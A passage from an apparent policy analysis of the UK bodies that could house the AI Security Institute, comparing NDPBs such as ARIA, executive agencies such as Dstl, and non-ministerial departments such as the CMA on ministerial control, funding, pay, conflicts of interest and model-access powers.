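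NPL already runs the UK Telecoms Lab, a testing service somewhat like the Institute's. Telecoms operators and equipment makers use it to check the security of equipment before deploying it. The science department paid NPL £18.3 million to set up the lab and manage it for the first year. It awarded the contract without competition, according to Find a Tender, the government's procurement website. The department justified this partly by NPL's neutrality as a public corporation. But the government paid for the lab's launch, so NPL's neutrality did not depend on winning business from the companies it would test.

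A public body can sell some tests without the whole organisation becoming a public corporation. In November 2026, ONS classified the trading company of Wales's national museums as a public corporation because sales covered more than half its costs, while the museum body that owns it remained in central government. A testing body could likewise use grants for its security work and sell optional services through a subsidiary. It would need to keep the two separate so that a developer could not get gentler treatment in a security test by buying services from the subsidiary.

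## Non-departmental public bodies, which have their own boards

Sir Leo Pliatzky, a former senior Treasury official, coined the term "non-departmental public body" (NDPB) in a 1980 report. Margaret Thatcher's government had asked him to review the organisations loosely called "quangos", short for quasi-autonomous non-governmental organisations. The Cabinet Office's 2006 guide, *Public bodies*, calls "quango" misleading because NDPBs are governmental.

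By the usual definition, an NDPB is not part of a department and so operates "to a greater or lesser extent at arm's length from ministers". Ministers may be able to direct most of an NDPB's work or almost none of it, depending largely on the Act that created the body.

Most NDPBs depend on public money, so an AI testing body that left its department without enough paying customers to support itself would probably become one. In 2024 Peter Kyle, then science secretary, promised to make the AI Security Institute an arm's-length body, though not all arm's-length bodies are NDPBs.

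### Executive and advisory bodies

An executive NDPB carries out work for the government, such as regulating an industry, funding research or protecting rivers. It has its own legal personality, staff and budget.

An advisory NDPB is normally a committee of outside experts. It has formal terms of reference and meets at least once a year, but officials in the sponsor department usually support it and the department pays its costs. If more than two-thirds of its members are public servants, the Cabinet Office is unlikely to class it as an NDPB. Tribunals can also be NDPBs, but the government now puts all new ones inside HM Courts and Tribunals Service, an executive agency.

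A body with the power to require access to AI models would have to be an executive NDPB. Most advisory committees are not legal persons, so they could not hold the power in their own name. They also lack the engineers and secure computers to run tests, and cannot sign contracts protecting a developer's secrets. Parliament could give a committee legal personality, as a few advisory NDPBs already have, but a committee that demanded models and tested them would be doing executive work even if it were called advisory.

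An advisory committee could still work alongside a testing team, recommending which dangers to test for or saying publicly that a minister had ignored a worrying result. The Institute for Government's *Public bodies* notes that bodies with advisory functions tend to have the most independence from ministers. One likely reason is that they have few powers a minister would want to control.

### Setting up an executive body

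The government normally needs legislation to create an executive NDPB that will depend on continuing public funding. That legislation usually makes the NDPB a body corporate, which can hold a model-access power directly.

Ministers can sometimes hand a programme to a company limited by guarantee without a new Act, if Parliament has already authorised spending on it. The Institute might be able to leave its department this way. The new company could employ testers and sign agreements with developers, but it could not force them to cooperate.

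Ministers, or officials acting for them, normally appoint an NDPB's chair and board. The board oversees the chief executive and answers to the minister for the body's performance. The minister answers to Parliament for the body's effectiveness, its continued existence and how much independence it has.

The board of an NDPB, unlike officials in a directorate, has to obey only the directions that the law allows the minister to give. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, is one example. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the Secretary of State can give HSE directions about its functions, but not about enforcement in a particular case. A similar clause for AI testing would let a minister require more work on biological weapons, but not gentler treatment of a named company.

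HSE's employees are civil servants, unlike most NDPB staff, because HSE is one of a few NDPBs with Crown status. If the Institute became an NDPB with Crown status, its staff could remain in the civil service, and the nationality rules for civil servants would continue to apply.

Most executive NDPBs rely on grant in aid, which the sponsor department pays in instalments during the year. Because the money is part of the department's Estimate, Parliament does not usually vote on it separately, and ministers decide how much the body gets. Some bodies rely on fees or levies instead. The Institute for Government found that 67 of 295 arm's-length bodies received no government funding in 2019/20.

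### What the law says about ARIA

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is an executive NDPB that funds scientific research with a high risk of failure but potentially large benefits. Ministers designed it to have unusual freedom. *Legal establishment of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (Shapps, 2023) reports that it began with £800 million of government backing. ARIA has no powers to compel private companies. Much of its research concerns AI, and in July 2025 it signed a collaboration agreement with the Institute.

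The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* establishes ARIA as a body corporate and states that it is not a servant or agent of the Crown. The table shows the main powers the Act gives the Secretary of State.

| Subject | What the Secretary of State can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chair and other non-executive members | Appoint them, and remove them on any grounds the Secretary of State considers appropriate | The Government Chief Scientific Adviser has a seat automatically |
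| Executive members | Appoint the first chief executive; block or remove others | Can block or remove only on national security grounds |
| ARIA's work | Give directions that ARIA must follow | Only on national security grounds |
| Money | Make grants and attach conditions | None, but no duty to make a grant either |
| Staff pay | Give or refuse consent | None in the Act |
| Abolition | Dissolve ARIA by regulations | Not before February 2032, and both Houses must approve |

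The chair appoints the executive members, except for the first chief executive. A chief executive can serve at most two terms of up to five years each. Non-executive members must form a majority of the board, so the minister's appointees will normally outnumber the managers.

The Secretary of State's power to give national security directions leaves ARIA fairly free, because most of its research has little to do with security. The same power would restrict the AI Security Institute much more, because it studies weapons development and cyber-attacks, and a minister could argue that almost any decision about its work affected national security. Under the Act, a direction only has to seem "necessary or expedient" to the Secretary of State, who does not have to publish it. An Act for an AI testing body could require ministers to report each direction to Parliament, except for details that would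 cause harm if disclosed.

ARIA must also give the Secretary of State any information they request in connection with their functions towards it. This duty overrides promises of confidentiality, but not data protection law or legal privilege. A developer might hesitate to show an NDPB its unreleased models if a minister could obtain the results this way. But a minister who could not see them might learn of a serious danger too late. A bill could allow disclosure to ministers but restrict what they did with commercial secrets.

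Unlike most public bodies, ARIA does not have to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. It must still publish who receives its programme funding, except where this would harm national security. The government also wanted ARIA to buy goods and services quickly, and techUK's *UK Government announces the creation of ARIA* describes a planned exemption from public procurement rules. The 2022 Act exempts ARIA from the Scottish procurement regulations.

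The *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), between ARIA and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives ARIA some of its freedom but has no legal force. It promises ARIA "maximum autonomy" over its choice of research. ARIA decides what to fund and when to announce it, though it should try to give DSIT advance notice of major announcements. The agreement also says that novel or contentious research should not count as novel or contentious spending, which normally needs Treasury consent.

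Ministers could agree similar terms with an AI testing body, including a promise to let it publish its results without political interference. But a later government could renegotiate the agreement without going to Parliament. To secure publication, Parliament would need to put a duty to publish in the Act.

### Pay and hiring at ARIA

ARIA's freedom over pay came from the Chancellor, not from the 2022 Act. The Treasury normally has to approve senior salaries above certain thresholds, but in September 2022 the Chancellor let ARIA exceed them for 24 senior staff. The exemption lasts ten years and covers four executives and 20 programme managers, scientists or heads of unit.

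ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) shows the results. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, joined in February 2026 from DARPA, the American military research agency. Her salary is £380,000 to £385,000 a year, and performance pay would add £40,000 to £45,000 over a full year. The median employee earned £92,925, and a quarter of staff earned about £140,000 or more.

These salaries overstate ARIA's pay advantage over the civil service, because ARIA contributes only a basic 5% of salary to staff pensions, and civil servants normally have much more generous pensions. Even so, ARIA has recruited quickly, growing from 53 staff at the end of March 2025 to 86 a year later. The chair reported hundreds of highly qualified applicants from around the world for Fisher's post. Since ARIA is outside the Crown, the civil service nationality rules do not apply to its staff, though foreign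 recruits may still need visas and security checks.

ARIA also uses many temporary contracts. In March 2026 it had the equivalent of 38.5 full-time permanent staff and 29.8 on fixed terms. The rest were secondees and contractors. It hires programme directors in groups, and the third group is due to start in May 2027. Staff turnover was 17.3% in 2025–26, including staff whose contracts had expired.

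An AI testing body could use fixed terms to bring in people who had recently worked on advanced models. Some of them would then return to the companies whose models they had been testing. The Institute has more than a hundred technical experts, and an exemption the size of ARIA's would cover less than a quarter of them. The Treasury could agree a larger exemption, but in principle it could do that for a directorate too. Becoming an NDPB would therefore help more with nationality rules than with pay.

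### The chair's job at Anthropic

Matt Clifford, a technology investor and former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, was ARIA's first chair. In September 2025 he began a new term that would have lasted until August 2030. On 31 July 2026, officials learned that he intended to take a job at Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the Institute tests. They decided he could do both jobs under certain safeguards, which they agreed with him in August. The news became public on 2 September.

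Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee on science and technology, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Her letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), described Clifford's new post as a global lobbying role. She wrote that keeping both posts created "a clear conflict of interest", because ARIA invests public money in research and much of that research involves AI. Onwurah asked:

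- how the government would maintain confidence in ARIA's independence;
- what assessment it had made before letting Clifford keep his post;
- what would stop him sharing commercially valuable information from ARIA;
- whether a conflict could ever be too serious to manage by having someone step out of particular decisions.

Clifford resigned before the government replied. He wrote that he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). On 7 September a second committee, the Business and Trade Committee, complained that the department had not told it directly about the resignation. Its chair, Liam Byrne, questioned in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) whether the existing rules could identify and prevent such conflicts before the government approved an appointment,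 and asked the government to publish its assessment.

The science minister, Chris McDonald, replied to Onwurah on 18 September that officials had assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies (McDonald, 2026). Their safeguards required Clifford to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and not to use ARIA's information to Anthropic's advantage.

McDonald had agreed that Clifford would remain as chair until 6 November, under further conditions. Clifford had to stay out of decisions about the wider AI sector that could disproportionately benefit Anthropic. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during this period, and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's process for managing conflicts. In his letter, he did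 not include the original assessment or say when a conflict would be too serious for safeguards to work.

ARIA was also an Anthropic customer. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, citing the technology publication Sifted, reports that ARIA held a commercial licence with the company, as it did with other AI providers. Anthropic said that ARIA's executives handled the commercial discussions and that Clifford took no part in them and could not see them. Neither committee's letter accused him of misusing his position.

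Conflicts like this are likely in an NDPB close to industry because most of its board members work part-time. ARIA paid its chair only £25,000 to £30,000 in 2025–26, so it could not reasonably expect him to give up other work. Its board also included a senior executive at Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug discovery company owned by Alphabet, and a senior fellow at the chipmaker Intel. ARIA wants people with this experience and publishes their interests.

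The arrangements also relied heavily on the chair. The framework agreement requires ARIA's chair to ensure that ARIA has a robust policy on conflicts of interest. Here the chair had the conflict, so the department had to judge it. The public learned of the department's decision only after officials had agreed the safeguards.

Stepping out of decisions would work much less well at an AI testing body. ARIA funds research in many fields, so its chair could leave when the board discussed AI companies, but a testing body would discuss them at almost every meeting. If its chair worked for one developer, even a decision about a rival's model could benefit the chair's employer. A ban on new partnerships with that developer, like the one at ARIA, would make little sense for a body meant to test that developer's models.

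An Act could instead bar board members from working for AI developers or owning their shares, and require them to wait after leaving the board before joining one. The Office of Communications Act 2002 has a milder rule, which requires the Secretary of State to check that Ofcom's non-executive members have no interests likely to harm their work. Strict rules would leave fewer candidates who understood advanced models. A testing body could still consult industry experts through a separate committee that had no say over tests or publication.

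A directorate can have similar conflicts of interest when it hires from AI companies or its staff leave to join them. However, it has no part-time board of outsiders in charge, and civil service rules cover its permanent staff's outside work and the jobs they take after leaving. An NDPB would need to write equivalent rules for its board and staff.

### How independent an NDPB really is

The Institute for Government says NDPBs are more independent of ministers than executive agencies. This is partly because the Cabinet Office is more likely to classify a body as an NDPB if it needs considerable freedom.

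ARIA has the most independence over individual projects. The Secretary of State cannot direct it to fund a particular laboratory or to cancel a disappointing programme, except on national security grounds.

ARIA has less independence over its funding. Its grant in aid rose from £31.5 million in 2024–25 to £137.5 million in 2025–26 as its research programmes expanded, but ministers could reduce it without changing the Act. At the end of March 2026, ARIA's debts exceeded its assets by £13.2 million, partly because its accounts record grant in aid only when the money arrives. ARIA needs further payments from the department to meet its commitments, although the shortfall is not a sign of financial trouble. A minister could not order ARIA to stop a project, but could cut its budget until the board had to choose which projects to stop.

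Ministers also have influence through appointments. A non-executive member of ARIA who wants a second term needs the approval of the Secretary of State, who has wide grounds for dismissal. Board members may therefore avoid upsetting the minister even if no one threatens to remove them.

Governments can also abolish NDPBs that were set up by an Act. In March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish NHS England, an executive NDPB with its own statutory powers and a far larger budget than ARIA's. The government needed legislation to do this, which gives MPs a chance to object, but a government with a large majority can usually pass it. ARIA's protection until 2032 only prevents ministers from dissolving it by regulations, and Parliament could repeal the 2022 Act at any time.

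The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) shows that an NDPB can have stronger protection. Its published forecasts of the economy and public finances often embarrass the government. Under the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011, it has complete discretion over how it does its work, as long as it is objective, transparent and impartial. The Chancellor needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss its chair.

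Parliament could protect AI testers in the same way, by giving them discretion over their methods and findings and giving a Commons committee a veto over who led them. Funding would remain a weak point, because an AI testing body would normally depend on its sponsor department for money, just as the OBR is funded through the Treasury, whose plans it assesses.

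## Executive agencies, which are managed separately inside a department

An executive agency is part of a government department with its own chief executive, targets and accounts. If ministers turned the AI Security Institute into one, it might gain more say over pay and hiring. It would have no new powers over AI companies, and ministers would keep legal control of it.

### The Next Steps report

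Executive agencies come from a report known as *The Next Steps*, which Margaret Thatcher's government published in February 1988. Kate Jenkins, Karen Caines and Andrew Jackson wrote it for the Efficiency Unit, a small team that looked for ways to run government better and more cheaply. People often credit it to the unit's head, Sir Robin Ibbs, but the three authors' names are on the cover, according to Civil Service World's *One step forward, two steps back?*

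Earlier reforms had disappointed. The unit had organised short studies of departments to find savings, but in March 1986 the National Audit Office found that departments had achieved only £51 million of the £215 million identified. The Financial Management Initiative aimed to give managers better information and more control over their budgets, but many people thought it had made little progress. The Institute for Government's *Reforming the Civil Service* (2012) quotes a former chief of staff of the unit, who saw little incentive in the civil service for "determined management or cost control".

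*The Next Steps* traced the problem to the way departments worked. About 95% of civil servants delivered services, such as paying benefits or issuing driving licences, but senior officials had mostly risen through policy work and spent much of their time supporting ministers. Few had run a large operation. The report also argued that the civil service was too big and varied to manage as a single organisation.

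Their remedy was to put a chief executive in charge of each service. The department would set the policy, budget and targets in a framework document, and delegate authority to the chief executive to manage staff and money within it. In theory, a chief executive with that much freedom could not blame headquarters for missing a target, and headquarters would have less reason to interfere.

In October 1987 ministers agreed to commit the government "wholeheartedly" to this approach, according to the Home Civil Service's official note *Improving Management in Government*. A follow-up paper, *Improving Management in Government* (1988), records that Thatcher asked at the same meeting for work on reclaiming ministerial control of quangos. Ministers were therefore willing to give managers inside departments more freedom while considering whether to take some away from bodies outside them.

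In May 1991 the Prime Minister told MPs that the government had already set up 50 executive agencies, and that nearly half of all civil servants would soon be working under Next Steps principles (Hansard, *HC Deb 16 May 1991 vol 191 cc247-8W*, 1991).

### How an agency works

The main official guide to agencies is the Cabinet Office's *Executive Agencies*, from 2018.

**Legal powers.** An agency has no legal personality, so it cannot hold powers itself. Its staff can normally use the minister's powers under the Carltona principle, as a directorate's staff can. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency licenses medicines this way.

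**Ministerial control.** The minister sets the agency's strategic objectives and approves its corporate plan, which covers at least three years. The chief executive runs the agency day to day and answers to the minister for its performance. A senior official in the department manages the chief executive, who can still approach the minister directly when necessary.

When MPs ask a parliamentary question about an agency's work, the minister normally answers with a reply the chief executive has prepared. Select committees normally hear from the chief executive directly, but may also call the minister and the department's permanent head.

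The department remains the legal employer of an agency's staff, so civil service rules on recruitment, nationality and conduct still apply. The Cabinet Office says that the chief executive should generally have authority over pay, grading and promotion within those rules. The framework document sets out the extent of this authority. An agency that wants different terms because of its local job market needs agreement from its department, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury.

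An agency's budget is part of its department's Estimate, and central spending controls usually apply to the agency as they do to the department. The department's permanent head appoints the agency's chief executive as its accounting officer. The agency publishes its own annual report and accounts, which the National Audit Office audits, and the department includes the same figures in its accounts.

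A directorate can have a capable head and a clear budget without being an executive agency. Agency status makes the arrangement more formal and gives outsiders more information about it.

### Two models of governance

The Cabinet Office offers departments two ways to govern an agency.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When to use it | The agency works closely with its department, or is too small for a full board | The agency needs more independence, or is large or important enough to need outside scrutiny |
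| Board | Senior managers, chaired by the chief executive | Senior managers and outside members, with an outside chair |
| Audit and risk | The department's committee | The agency's own committee, with an outside chair |
| Final decisions | Chief executive | Chief executive |

In Model 2, the minister appoints the chair and may appoint the other outside members. The board advises and challenges the chief executive, who should depart from its direction only in very exceptional circumstances and with a clear reason. An NDPB's board has more authority because it is in charge of a separate organisation.

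The Institute is small enough for Model 1, but Model 2 would suit its work better. Where independence is particularly important, the Cabinet Office suggests that departments consider giving outside members a majority on the board. Such a board could object if a minister tried to soften a test report, and its members could resign in protest, but it could not legally stop the minister. Any members from the AI industry would also bring conflicts of interest like those at ARIA.

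The Institute would be an imperfect fit as an executive agency. The Cabinet Office wants agencies to concentrate on delivering services, and considers work with many routine transactions especially suitable. The Institute provides a service by testing models, but it also researches new dangers and advises the Prime Minister. These activities would not rule it out, because an agency may advise on policy in highly specialist or technical areas as long as this does not overshadow its main work.

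### Creating and closing an agency

Ministers can create an executive agency without an Act of Parliament because the department already employs the staff, owns the property and has legal authority to do the work. Ministers are only changing how they manage the work. Treasury and Cabinet Office ministers must approve the plan, and the department then announces it to Parliament in a written statement.

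To merge two of its agencies, a department needs approval from the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, who is a minister. To close one, it also needs approval from the Minister for the Cabinet Office. To take back some of an agency's functions, it needs only its own minister's agreement, as long as officials keep the Treasury and Cabinet Office informed. A minister could therefore move an AI testing agency's most sensitive work back into the department without closing the agency.

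The UK Space Agency was founded in 2010. In August 2025 the government announced that the science department would absorb it by April 2026. It would lose its agency status but keep its name and brand. The department said this would cut duplication and ensure "clear ministerial oversight" of decisions, according to Civil Service World's *UK Space Agency to become unit within DSIT*.

### The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory

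The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is a useful comparison for the Institute because it is a government laboratory whose specialist staff need security clearance. It provides research and scientific advice to the armed forces and other parts of government, mainly from Porton Down in Wiltshire. The government set it up in 2001 when it partly privatised a larger defence research agency. It now has around 4,800 staff, according to Dstl's *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons* (2026), so it is far bigger than the Institute.

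The Ministry of Defence's framework document for Dstl, *Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl)* (2025), describes it as an executive agency. The document has no legal force. Dstl's board has an outside chair and other outside members, much as in Model 2. A defence minister approves Dstl's corporate plan but stays out of day-to-day matters.

The ministry owns Dstl and is its main customer, and it separates the two roles, as the science department does with the National Physical Laboratory. The ministry's chief operating officer oversees how well Dstl runs, and the ministry's chief scientific adviser commissions most of the research.

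#### From trading fund to departmental budget

Until April 2017, Dstl was a trading fund, outside the usual system in which Parliament votes money. Ministers ended this status through secondary legislation. Dstl remained an executive agency, but its spending became part of the Ministry of Defence's Estimate.

Dstl still charges its customers. The ministry pays enough to cover Dstl's cash operating costs, and outside customers pay the full economic cost, including a contribution towards buildings and equipment. The ministry pays separately for most of Dstl's capital investment. In 2024–25 the ministry provided 93% of Dstl's £970 million in customer income, according to Dstl's annual report and accounts (2025).

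This system did not protect Dstl when the ministry needed to save money. Dstl's total income fell from £1,102 million to £971 million in a year, mainly because the ministry cut back its core research programme. Dstl's spending on research by universities and companies fell from £461 million to £336 million. It also postponed some investment in its own sites and equipment to help balance the ministry's finances.

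An AI testing agency that charged other departments for its work would face the same risk. Charges would show what each test cost and might discourage departments from requesting unnecessary tests. But if the agency's own department were its main customer, its income would depend on that department's budget.

#### Pay

Defence minister Quin confirmed in *Porton Down* (2021) that Dstl can set its own pay rates and terms for its civil servants. It also has its own grading system and a fellowship scheme that lets leading experts advance without taking on more management. This is useful in a laboratory where the best scientist may be a poor manager or not want to manage.

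These freedoms have limits. The ministry and the Treasury must approve Dstl's overall pay deal, and its most senior staff are paid under rules for the whole civil service. Dstl says the pay agreement it negotiated for 2022 to 2025 significantly improved what it could offer.

Dstl still pays much less than ARIA.

| | Dstl, 2024–25 | ARIA, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Median pay | £44,565 | £92,925 |
| A quarter of staff earned at least | About £55,000 | About £140,000 |
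| Chief executive's salary | £165,000–£170,000 | £380,000–£385,000 |
| Employer's pension contribution | 28.97% of pensionable pay | 5% of salary (basic) |

Including employer pension contributions, median pay is roughly £57,000 at Dstl and £98,000 at ARIA. Part of the gap comes from ARIA's Treasury exemption and part from the mix of jobs, because Dstl has many administrators and technicians while ARIA is small and has a high proportion of senior specialists. Even so, Dstl's example suggests that agency status alone would not bring an AI testing body's salaries close to those at AI companies.

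#### Recruitment

Dstl's chief executive can recruit directly and run campaigns for scarce skills. However, after consulting Dstl, the ministry's chief operating officer can restrict its recruitment during the year if headquarters' operational or financial needs require this. The officer can also suspend Dstl's other exemptions from ministry policies.

In 2024–25 the government and the ministry imposed recruitment controls, and Dstl concentrated its hiring on priority posts. It took on just over 130 new starters, fewer than three for every 100 employees, and brought in 51 people on secondment from the civil service and elsewhere. Staff turnover was 5.4%, which implies about 270 departures. These figures show that permission to recruit directly is of little use to an agency when its department wants fewer staff. They aren't evidence that Dstl had trouble finding candidates, because it was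 deliberately shrinking.

The low turnover, down from 6.9% the year before, is a better sign. But some Dstl scientists work in fields with few private employers, while people who can test advanced AI models have many other options. Dstl also relies on contractors. In March 2025 it had 119 who earned at least £245 a day, 37 of whom had been there for four years or more.

Other public laboratories have similar difficulties. In its November 2023 response to a review of research organisations, the government acknowledged that public sector research establishments found it hard to recruit and keep staff, according to DSIT.

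#### Targets and reorganisation

Dstl had six main published targets in 2024–25. It met one, came within an accepted margin of three and missed two. For example, it completed 82% of its research milestones on time, against a target of more than 85%.

The two targets it missed concerned the amount of work per employee and the share of spending on outside researchers. Dstl blamed factors beyond its control, including savings the ministry had imposed. This is a weakness in the Next Steps idea, because a chief executive cannot fairly be held responsible for a target if the department changes the budget halfway through. The annual report does at least let MPs see both the missed targets and the cuts. It also shows that government auditors could give only "limited assurance" about Dstl's governance, risk management and internal controls.

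In April 2025 the ministry moved Dstl into a new group under its National Armaments Director, who is responsible for buying and supporting military equipment. By September, Dstl's chief executive reported to that director, and the ministry was reviewing whether Dstl should remain an arm's-length body (Pollard, 2025, *Defence*). The government's online record, *Defence Science and Technology Laboratory*, still listed Dstl as an executive agency in February 2026.

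Agency status can mean little. Defence Equipment and Support, another of the group's agencies, kept its status for another year when it was fully integrated into the group in April 2026, but its work now comes under the group's directors general, according to its *Defence Equipment Support Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026).

### What the Institute would gain

Agency status would make the Institute's chief executive personally responsible to Parliament for its spending. The chief executive could also take a concern straight to the minister, which might help if officials elsewhere in the department wanted to delay a test or play down a result.

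Separate accounts would make cuts easier to notice. MPs can see from Dstl's accounts how much its income fell and what work suffered, but they often cannot do this for a directorate. However, an agency's accounts usually appear months after the financial year ends, so MPs might learn of a cut too late to reverse it.

Published targets could help too, if ministers chose them carefully. A target for the number of models tested might encourage quick, easy tests, and the Institute could miss it because companies refused access. It would be better to measure how often the Institute finished testing before a model's release, counting only models it received in time, and how quickly it published its findings.

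The benefits for pay and hiring are less certain. Ministers could give an agency its own grades and let experts advance without becoming managers. But much higher salaries would still need Treasury approval, and the civil service nationality rules would still apply.

Ministers would keep the legal control over tests and publication that they have in a directorate, and companies could still refuse to give the institute access to their models.

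An agency would also need its own accounts and audit, and probably more administrative staff. Because the Institute is small, this could take money and attention away from testing. The change would be most worthwhile if the Institute grew considerably or if its managers could show that departmental rules were slowing its work.

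## Non-ministerial departments, which have no minister in charge

A non-ministerial department is a government department run by a board or office-holder instead of a minister. The government's guidance page *Public bodies* lists HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the energy regulator Ofgem and the Food Standards Agency as examples. If the AI Security Institute became a non-ministerial department, ministers could direct its work only where an Act allowed it. But the government rarely thinks a new one is justified, and the Institute would be a weak candidate.

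### From tax boards to regulators

Boards of commissioners have collected customs duties since the seventeenth century. The Board of Inland Revenue, founded in 1849, collected income tax until 2005, when it merged with Customs and Excise to form HMRC. Ministers decide tax policy, but according to HM Treasury they never interfere in HMRC's decisions about individual taxpayers, so a minister cannot have an opponent's tax affairs investigated or reduce a friend's bill.

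Margaret Thatcher's government used non-ministerial departments to regulate the utilities it privatised. When it sold shares in BT in 1984, it set up the telecoms regulator Oftel under a Director General. By 1990 it had set up similar offices for gas, water and electricity. The privatised companies still faced little competition, so someone had to limit their prices. Investors would have paid less for the shares if they had expected ministers to hold prices down before elections. The government also kept nearly half of BT, so a minister who set its prices would have affected the value of the government's own shares.

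Ofsted, the schools inspectorate for England, followed in 1992. School inspectors had previously worked inside the education department, so they were in effect reporting on the results of their own ministers' policies.

The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000, after the crisis over BSE, or "mad cow disease". The agriculture ministry had been responsible for both supporting farmers and protecting consumers, and many people no longer trusted its assurances that beef was safe. The Food Standards Act 1999 made protecting public health the new agency's main objective and allowed it to publish its advice to ministers. An AI testing body would face a similar conflict, because the government wants AI companies to invest in the UK and also wants to know whether their models are dangerous.

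The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took over from the Office of Fair Trading and the Competition Commission in April 2014. Until the Enterprise Act 2002, ministers had the final say on many mergers, which exposed them to lobbying by the companies involved. The Act gave most of these decisions to the two older bodies, and the CMA now makes them. Ministers can still intervene in a few kinds of merger, such as those that affect the range of news media.

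### Control, staff and money

The law usually gives a non-ministerial department's functions to its board or office-holder. A related ministerial department may set a broad strategy, but ministers need a legal power to give the non-ministerial department orders. Under the Food Standards Act 1999, for example, the Secretary of State can direct the Food Standards Agency to put right a serious failure to carry out its duties.

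A minister from the related department still answers for the body in Parliament and can propose changes to its legislation. Ministers can also take away some of its work. In 2010 the government moved nutrition policy in England from the Food Standards Agency to the Department of Health but left the agency in charge of food safety.

Staff in non-ministerial departments are civil servants, so this form would not make it easier for the Institute to hire foreign researchers. Ministers might still want civil servants to work under an independent board. The Health and Safety Executive works this way as an NDPB with Crown status, but the Cabinet Office says departments should not create more NDPBs of that kind, so a non-ministerial department would be the main alternative.

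A non-ministerial department negotiates its budget directly with the Treasury and normally has its own Estimate and accounting officer. A sponsor department cannot quietly take its money during the year to pay for something else, as it might take a directorate's. But a non-ministerial department has no minister to argue for it in a spending review.

### Two founding Acts

Not all non-ministerial departments have legal personality. The Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 established the CMA as a body corporate. The Criminal Justice Act 1987 set up the Serious Fraud Office, which investigates and prosecutes complex fraud, but did not make it a body corporate. Parliament gave the investigation powers to the office's Director, who works under the "superintendence" of the Attorney General, a minister.

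| | Competition and Markets Authority | Serious Fraud Office |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Body corporate | Office without its own legal personality |
| Who holds the investigation powers | The authority | The Director |
| Usual defendant in court | The authority | The Director |

Either arrangement could work for a model-access power, although only an authority could own computers and sign agreements with developers in its own name.

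The wording of the power could matter more than which body holds it. In 2017 the Serious Fraud Office gave an executive of KBR Inc, an American engineering company, a notice demanding documents the company held abroad. The company had British subsidiaries but did not do business in the UK itself. In 2021 the Supreme Court quashed the notice, because nothing in the 1987 Act showed that Parliament had meant the power to cover a foreign company's documents overseas.

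The CMA was more successful under a different Act. The German parent companies of BMW and Volkswagen refused to hand over documents for a cartel investigation, arguing that the CMA could not demand them from companies abroad, but the Court of Appeal sided with the CMA. Many of the most advanced AI models belong to American companies, so a bill should state explicitly whether a model-access power applies to companies and computers outside the UK.

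### How the Competition and Markets Authority works

*Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013, Schedule 4* sets out the CMA's constitution. The Secretary of State appoints the chair, the other board members and the chief executive, all for up to five years at a time. Excluding the chair, no more than half of the board members may be CMA staff. The Secretary of State can remove a member only for incapacity, misbehaviour or failure to carry out their duties. ARIA's non-executive members have much weaker protection against removal.

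Groups drawn from a separate panel decide the CMA's in-depth merger investigations, a system the CMA inherited from the Competition Commission. Panel members serve for up to eight years, and the Secretary of State can reappoint them only to finish a case, so they have no reason to please a minister in the hope of a second term. Parliament could apply the same rule to people who decide whether an AI model has passed a test.

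The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must consult the public on a draft annual plan and lay it before Parliament and the three devolved legislatures. The final plan must include the CMA's priorities and how it expects to divide its money between them. If the Secretary of State asks, the CMA can represent the UK government internationally on competition matters. An AI testing authority could do the same in its field, so the Institute could leave its ministerial department and still work with other governments.

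#### Information notices and court cases

The CMA's board can authorise staff to act for it, so an official can sign a notice requiring a company to provide information. The official uses the CMA's own power, not a minister's, so a minister who wanted to protect the company could not order the official to withdraw the notice.

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gave the CMA information powers that come close to a model-access power. When it investigates or regulates the largest technology companies under the Act, it can require them to hand over existing documents and to carry out a specified demonstration or test, which could show how an algorithm treats rival products. But it can use these powers only for its work on digital markets, which does not include checking whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon.

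Companies that challenge the CMA's decisions in court sue the CMA itself. When it ordered Facebook's owner, Meta, to sell the image company Giphy, Meta challenged the order in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. In 2022 the tribunal rejected almost all of Meta's arguments but found that the CMA had withheld information Meta needed to defend itself. The CMA reconsidered the case and reached the same conclusion. An AI testing authority would need enough lawyers to defend its decisions against companies as large as Meta.

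#### Funding and pay

The CMA gets most of its money through its own Estimate. It passes the fines it collects to the Exchequer, so it does not profit from them. The 2024 Act also lets it impose a levy on the technology companies it regulates most closely.

Having its own Estimate does not protect the CMA from cuts. According to news reports in early 2025, it planned to cut about a tenth of its staff to stay within its budget.

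Since 2018 the CMA has built a team of data scientists, engineers and other technologists who examine companies' algorithms and data. The CMA has its own pay scales for staff below the senior civil service, but under Schedule 4 the Minister for the Civil Service must approve the number of staff and their conditions of service. Central pay controls also apply, so an AI testing body with the same status would need a special agreement with the Treasury, like ARIA's, to pay much more.

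### The change of chair in January 2025

Marcus Bokkerink, a former management consultant, began a five-year term as the CMA's chair in September 2022. The government announced on 21 January 2025, less than halfway through his term, that he was stepping down. It appointed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, as interim chair for up to 18 months.

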